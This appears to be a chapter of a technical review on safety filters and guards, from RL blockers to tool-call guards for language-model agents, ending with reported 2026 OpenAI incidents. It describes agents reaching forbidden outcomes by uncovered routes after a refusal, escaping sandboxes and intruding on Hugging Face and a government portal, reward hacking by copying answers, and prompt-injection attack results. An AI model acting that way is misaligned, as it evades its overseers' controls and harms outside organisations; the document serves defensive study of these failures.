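A lower threshold makes a blocker more cautious. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low one, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. A low threshold helps with borderline cases, but not when the blocker gives a dangerous action a very low danger score. If a deadly move at the top of the screen gets a score of 0.001, even a threshold of 0.01 lets the move through.

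Learned models of the environment can make confident errors of this kind. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes filters that use a learned model to predict the consequences of an action. In one unfamiliar situation, the model predicted that the robot would jump from the edge of failure to a safe position, so the prediction gave no reason for the filter to intervene.

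Several newer systems therefore also block when they have too little evidence. In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a safety critic estimates both the risk of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate. If either exceeds its threshold, control passes to a recovery policy trained on demonstrations in which humans steered the robot away from danger. Shithil and Liu tested this during training on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that had to insert a USB plug. It reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with methods that use a similar recovery policy but react only to estimated risk. They do not claim that it prevents all violations, since both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data. The task reward stays the same when the recovery policy steps in, so the robot is not penalized for proposing risky actions.

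Other filters adjust their safety margins according to recent prediction errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes and assumes the worst case within a margin based on the observed errors. If a model had recently misjudged the delivery robot's position by up to 20 centimetres, such a filter would treat the robot as roughly 20 centimetres closer to the edge. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a related technique to adjust which regions its shield considers safe. When the model is reliable, these filters are less restrictive than a permanently low threshold. But they can respond to an error only after it has occurred, which may be too late near a stairwell.

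### Catastrophes that start early

The Atari experiments avoided a further problem by using only locally avoidable catastrophes. A human can recognise that the Pong paddle is about to enter the forbidden zone without being good at Pong. Losing a point, however, may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. To block such a catastrophe in time, the overseer has to understand the task well enough to recognise early mistakes, and the blocker has to learn to recognise such mistakes from examples in which nothing is visibly wrong.

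Ju and colleagues train a filter for a simulated four-legged robot, whose falls often begin with a bad step several moments earlier. They label a state unsafe if the robot falls within a fixed number of steps, and give the label less weight when the fall comes later, because the link between the state and the fall is less certain. Several networks are trained separately on these labels to estimate the probability that the robot will stay up, and the filter averages only the lowest estimates. If five networks give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.40, their average is about 0.85, but the average of the lowest two is 0.65. Under random disturbances and on uneven ground, the robot had fewer serious failures than robots trained with ordinary PPO or with a learned filter based on a one-step condition. Looking further ahead helped to prevent delayed falls, but it made the networks harder to train and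 could make the filter too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

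## Tests and incidents with language-model agents whose tool calls are blocked

A language model becomes an agent when a host program lets it use tools, such as a database search, a payment system or a command line. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments, for example "refund 40 dollars to card A". The host program carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. Developers can put a guard between the model and its tools to refuse certain calls before they take effect.

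### How a refused tool call differs from a shielded action

A guard that blocks a language-model agent's tool calls resembles a post-posed shield because it checks each call after the agent has chosen it. But developers usually add the guard at deployment, when the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. The theorems about Q-learning and Sarsa concern the policy that training produces, so they don't predict how a finished model will react to a blocked call.

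A language-model agent can react to a blocked tool call even after its training has ended, because the refusal becomes part of the text it reads. Unlike the delivery robot stuck on the landing, which sees the same state at every step, an agent that has just read "refused: the customer has not confirmed" is in a new state and may choose a different action. It can try several approaches within one task, and which ones it tries depends on how it learned to deal with obstacles during training.

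Suppose a shop's rule is that refunds may go to a new card only after the customer has confirmed the change. The agent proposes such a refund without asking, and the guard refuses. The agent can respond in several ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Retrying | It sends the same call again. |
| Meeting the requirement | It asks the customer to confirm, then sends the call again. |
| Choosing a permitted alternative | It refunds the card used for the purchase. |
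| Stopping | It tells the customer that it can't make the refund. |
| Reaching the forbidden outcome by another route | It pays the same amount to the new card as "compensation", with a tool that the rule doesn't cover. |

Only the compensation payment is a workaround. In a log, it can look the same as a permitted alternative, because in both cases the agent makes a different call and the guard allows it. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know what the rule was meant to prevent.

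### Refusals with and without a reason

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, tested whether agents respond better when the guard explains its refusals. They wrote the guard in Lean, a language for programs and for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It allows a call only if all of the following hold:

- at least one permit covers the call;
- every requirement that applies to the call is met;
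- no prohibition applies;
- none of the checks ends in an error, for instance because data are missing.

The rules can refer to earlier events, such as "the agent has looked up this order" or "nobody has changed this order before". The guard takes its facts from the company's database and its own log, so the agent can't meet a requirement by claiming that the customer agreed. Sankar and colleagues prove that the guard's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. The proof covers less than the one for a shield computed from a game, because the guard has no model of what might happen after a call. Like the proofs about shields, it assumes that the facts are accurate and that the agent can't bypass the guard.

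The test of the guard used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 45 rules for 43 tools. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each did 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks three times: once without a guard, once with a guard that reported only that a blocked call had not run, and once with a guard that also named the violated rule and gave a hint. Another language model played the customer.

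| All five models | No guard | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later carried out after the agent met the requirement | – | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents retried blocked actions less when they were given a reason for the block. Attempts per blocked action fell from about 1.6 to 1.4, and from 1.9 to 1.4 for the model with 2 billion parameters. Agents also met the missing requirement more often, in 9.1% of blocked actions compared with 5.5% without a reason. A difference this large would be unlikely if the reasons had no effect (p = 0.02). The evidence that reasons helped agents complete more tasks is weaker (p = 0.13).

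Even when given a reason for the block, agents recovered fewer than one in ten blocked actions. This figure overstates the problem because some actions should stay blocked. For example, if an airline's rules forbid cancelling a certain ticket, the customer's agreement doesn't make the cancellation permissible.

Most of the blocked calls would also have done no harm if they had been let through. When Sankar and colleagues checked the unguarded runs against the rules, they found 312 invalid calls, none of which took effect. Many of the refusals therefore resemble masks on invalid moves in a game. At least 33 forbidden calls did change something, and the true number may be higher because the check could not establish whether customers had consented. Since the guard stopped every forbidden call whether or not it gave a reason, the drop from 983 to 719 reflects less wasted effort, not fewer accidents.

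Unlike the other four models, the largest completed fewer tasks when it got reasons for refusals (71.2%) than when it didn't (75.9%), although its recoveries rose from 3 to 10. Sankar and colleagues point out that it solved 43 tasks only without reasons. In 35 of these, it received no refusals in the condition with reasons, so the reasons can't have caused the failure. The models generated text partly at random and attempted each task only once per condition, so the runs differed by chance. Chance could also account for some of the other four models' gains of 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points.

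A guard could also suggest a permitted alternative. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable, much as projection looks for the nearest safe action. A designer has to specify which changes preserve the user's intention. The search found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 calls that were refused because of the values in them, usually in a few milliseconds. In 64 of these cases, the change was to refund the original payment method. The search ran only after the experiment, so the agents never saw its suggestions, but in 22 of the 88 cases they made the same change themselves. They completed 16 of those 22 tasks and 7 of the other 66. Agents that made the change may have understood the task better, so this doesn't show that suggestions would have helped the rest.

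*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent one chance to correct a refused call. Its guard checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal and whether the arguments match what the user asked for. If a check fails, the agent receives the violated rule, the reason, the constraints and a reminder of the permitted goal. In tests with prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, 0.65% of attacks succeeded, and the agents' usefulness fell by 1.45% on average. However, the host executes the corrected call without checking it again, so this setup depends on the agent following the explanation, whereas the guard of Sankar and colleagues checks every new attempt.

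### The argument for hiding refusals

An explanation that helps an agent comply with a rule can also help it find the rule's limits. Guerin and Guerin (2026) argue in *KAIJU* that an agent that sees refusals can try variations until one passes. They therefore hide the guard's decisions from the model, which plans the tool calls while separate software executes them. As a result, the model can't tell a blocked tool from a broken one.

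Guerin and Guerin argue this from the design rather than from measurements. In support, they cite an earlier study in which attackers who adapted to what they observed broke through twelve defences more than 90% of the time. Those attackers were trying to defeat the defences, whereas the agent that benefits from an explanation is one that is trying to refund a customer and has not been told that it needs a confirmation.

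How much the reason given for a block reveals also depends on the rule. "The customer must confirm on the trusted screen" gives an agent little to exploit, because the agent can satisfy the rule only by doing what the shop wants. If the rule is a rough stand-in for the real concern, such as a limit on the size of a single payment, the agent can learn from the reason what to change so that the call passes. Langlois and Everitt describe this incentive to shape behaviour to a check, but here the agent can do so within a single task.

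Hiding the refusal also has a drawback. When a tool fails in Guerin and Guerin's system, a planning step may change the parameters, substitute another tool or skip the failed step. These are sensible responses to a fault, but if the tool failed because a rule forbids the outcome, substituting another tool is an attempt to get around the rule, and the planner has no information to distinguish the two cases. Later attempts still have to pass the guard, so hiding refusals is safest where the guard covers every route to the outcome. If the guard has gaps, it might be better to tell the agent that the outcome itself is forbidden.

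Sankar and colleagues' results don't settle whether giving agents reasons for refusals leads to more violations. They had a language model judge whether the agents' executed calls broke the shop's written policy, including parts that the formal rules left out. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a guard, 5.6% of runs with unexplained refusals and 6.5% of runs where refusals came with reasons. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance (p = 0.30), and an audit found that the judge was sometimes wrong.

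### When a needed tool is missing

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, studied what agents do when the tool they need is unavailable. The test shows how agents deal with a blocked path, although nothing in it is forbidden for safety reasons. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent must search for as it works. In some versions, the researchers replaced useful tools with ones that returned an error, returned a wrong answer without warning, or did something related but different. They always left at least one way to solve the task.

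GPT-5.4, an earlier model than those in the incidents described below, solved 51.9% of the tasks with the normal tools. It solved about 30% when only one solution path remained, and 11.4% when that path was the longest one. For 71.1% of the useless calls in failed runs of the blocked version, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward, so choosing an alternative was often harder than finding one.

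Models failed in characteristic ways:

| Model | Most common ending of a failed task | Share of failures in the blocked version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | says that it can't find the answer | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gives a wrong value | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | gives a wrong value | 71.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | keeps searching without an answer | 85.1% |

Liu and colleagues count giving up as a failure because the instructions told the models that every task had a solution. When a safety block stops an agent, giving up is often the right response. Continued searching needs watching, since a longer search has more chances to find an unguarded route. The benchmark can't measure that risk because it contains no forbidden outcome.

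The results also suggest that a guard risks spreading errors through the rest of a task if it hides a blocked action by returning an invented result. After a silent failure, the agents used the false value in a later call 42.2% of the time. After an explicit error, they never used the error message as data in a later call, though some went on looking for follow-up tools as if the call had worked. Hidden blocks are a milder problem for robots, which can usually observe that they have stopped.

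### Blocking effects instead of commands

Rules about tool calls apply to the agent's requests, but different requests can have the same effect. An agent with a command line can delete a file with a command, with a short script, or by running someone else's program that deletes it as a side effect. A rule that blocks commands containing the word "delete" misses the last case, while forbidding all scripts prevents most programming work.

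*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a guard that can block system calls, the requests by which a running program asks the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network. Any method the agent uses to delete a file requires a system call, which the guard can refuse before the file is deleted. In one test, a tool that was supposed to check a patch also tried to delete a password file. The guard refused the deletion but let the rest of the tool run, and the agent finished its task.

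A typical programming task triggers about 28,000 decisions about whether to allow a system call. A fixed list of 60 harmless patterns and a memory of earlier decisions handle nearly all of them. A language model decides the remaining eight or so, based on how safe the call is and how necessary it is for the task. The agent receives a refusal as an ordinary permission error, followed by a note about what the guard denied.

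Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting an agent to pursue them, such as planted instructions or a deceptive tool. They compared their guard with several others.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Programming tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Fixed rules on the text of tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Stopping a program after a harmful event | 33.8% | 76.5% |
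| System calls, with a language model as judge | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| System calls, with the fixed list only | 0% | 8.2% |

The rules on command text refused about a quarter of harmless tool calls, yet 89.4% of the attacks that used dishonest tools still succeeded. In 24 attacks, stopping the program after a harmful event came too late to reduce the damage. The fixed list blocked every attack only because it also blocked the agent from saving its work, so it passes the first of the four tests and fails the second.

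The system-call guard made mistakes too. It refused something harmless in 3.4% of ordinary tool calls, but only 0.25% failed as a result, because the guard usually blocked a small part of the action and the rest still worked. For example, a program that lists files may try to look up the owners' names and show their numbers if it can't. The guard also added 47 seconds to a task that otherwise took about a minute.

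Most of the attacks that got through consisted of steps that look harmless on their own, such as reading a configuration file. System calls show what a program does to the computer but reveal little about its purpose. In some cases they showed the judge that a program was writing to a settings file but not what it wrote. Joos and Pradel had to add a separate checkpoint to show the content of network requests, because the system call shows only an address.

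Their attacks followed fixed scripts and didn't try a new route after a refusal. The 10.6% is therefore like a blocker's error rate on held-out data, and an agent that searched for gaps could get past the blocker more often.

A guard on tool calls can't prevent harms that don't involve a tool call. Sankar and colleagues also tested their guard against prompt injection, and 289 attacks still succeeded. The guard didn't allow a call that changed anything in any of these attacks. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a wrong amount for a bill.

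### Incidents at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it runs certain training and evaluation tasks in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model's actions can affect. An internal research model was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

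OpenAI responded by stopping much more than the forbidden actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused all work in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening its safeguards, the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule that staff must pause the whole training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about an agent is false.

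On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have live internet access. The restrictions had blocked its direct request, but it then found a route they didn't cover. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second such pause in three months.

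The response was also slower than planned. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring detected the access after about 15 minutes and that a reviewer began investigating three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model took two actions outside the simulated network that it was allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, and that the institute considers this a possible cause. An agent that crosses a limit nobody stated or enforced has not worked around a block, unlike the September agent, which found another way after meeting a refusal.

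### What the incidents can establish

In the September incident, an agent responded to a refusal by reaching the forbidden outcome another way, outside any experiment designed to provoke this. OpenAI's accounts of the incidents don't give the number of refusals, so we can't calculate from them how often agents do this.

The number of workarounds is uncertain too. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found further cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some. Reviewers sometimes assumed that an agent had not reached an outside service because it had failed to get the information it was looking for. In another incident, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June, which OpenAI discovered only on 11 August. The company has notified dozens of outside organisations and expects its review to take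 months.

It is also hard to tell whether training caused the behaviour, though there is some evidence that it contributed. Axios reports that in one training run before the July incident, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned a reward for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead gained access to the original, copied the answer and earned the reward for a correct solution.

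Theory predicts this for a learner that maximises its return with a block in place. If the proper tool is broken, honest attempts get no reward, so training can reinforce only a workaround, even one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The agent may then try workarounds on tasks where somebody has forbidden a tool, since a fault and a prohibition can look the same to it. However, OpenAI says only that the rewards may have reinforced some of the behaviour, and finding a pattern in one training run doesn't prove that it caused the intrusion.

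The September incident complicates this explanation. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that it would not resume training that model "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". Rewards in other tasks could still have taught the agent to persist, and a behaviour can take many penalised attempts to become rare. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent also kept attempting a move that had been penalised throughout training.
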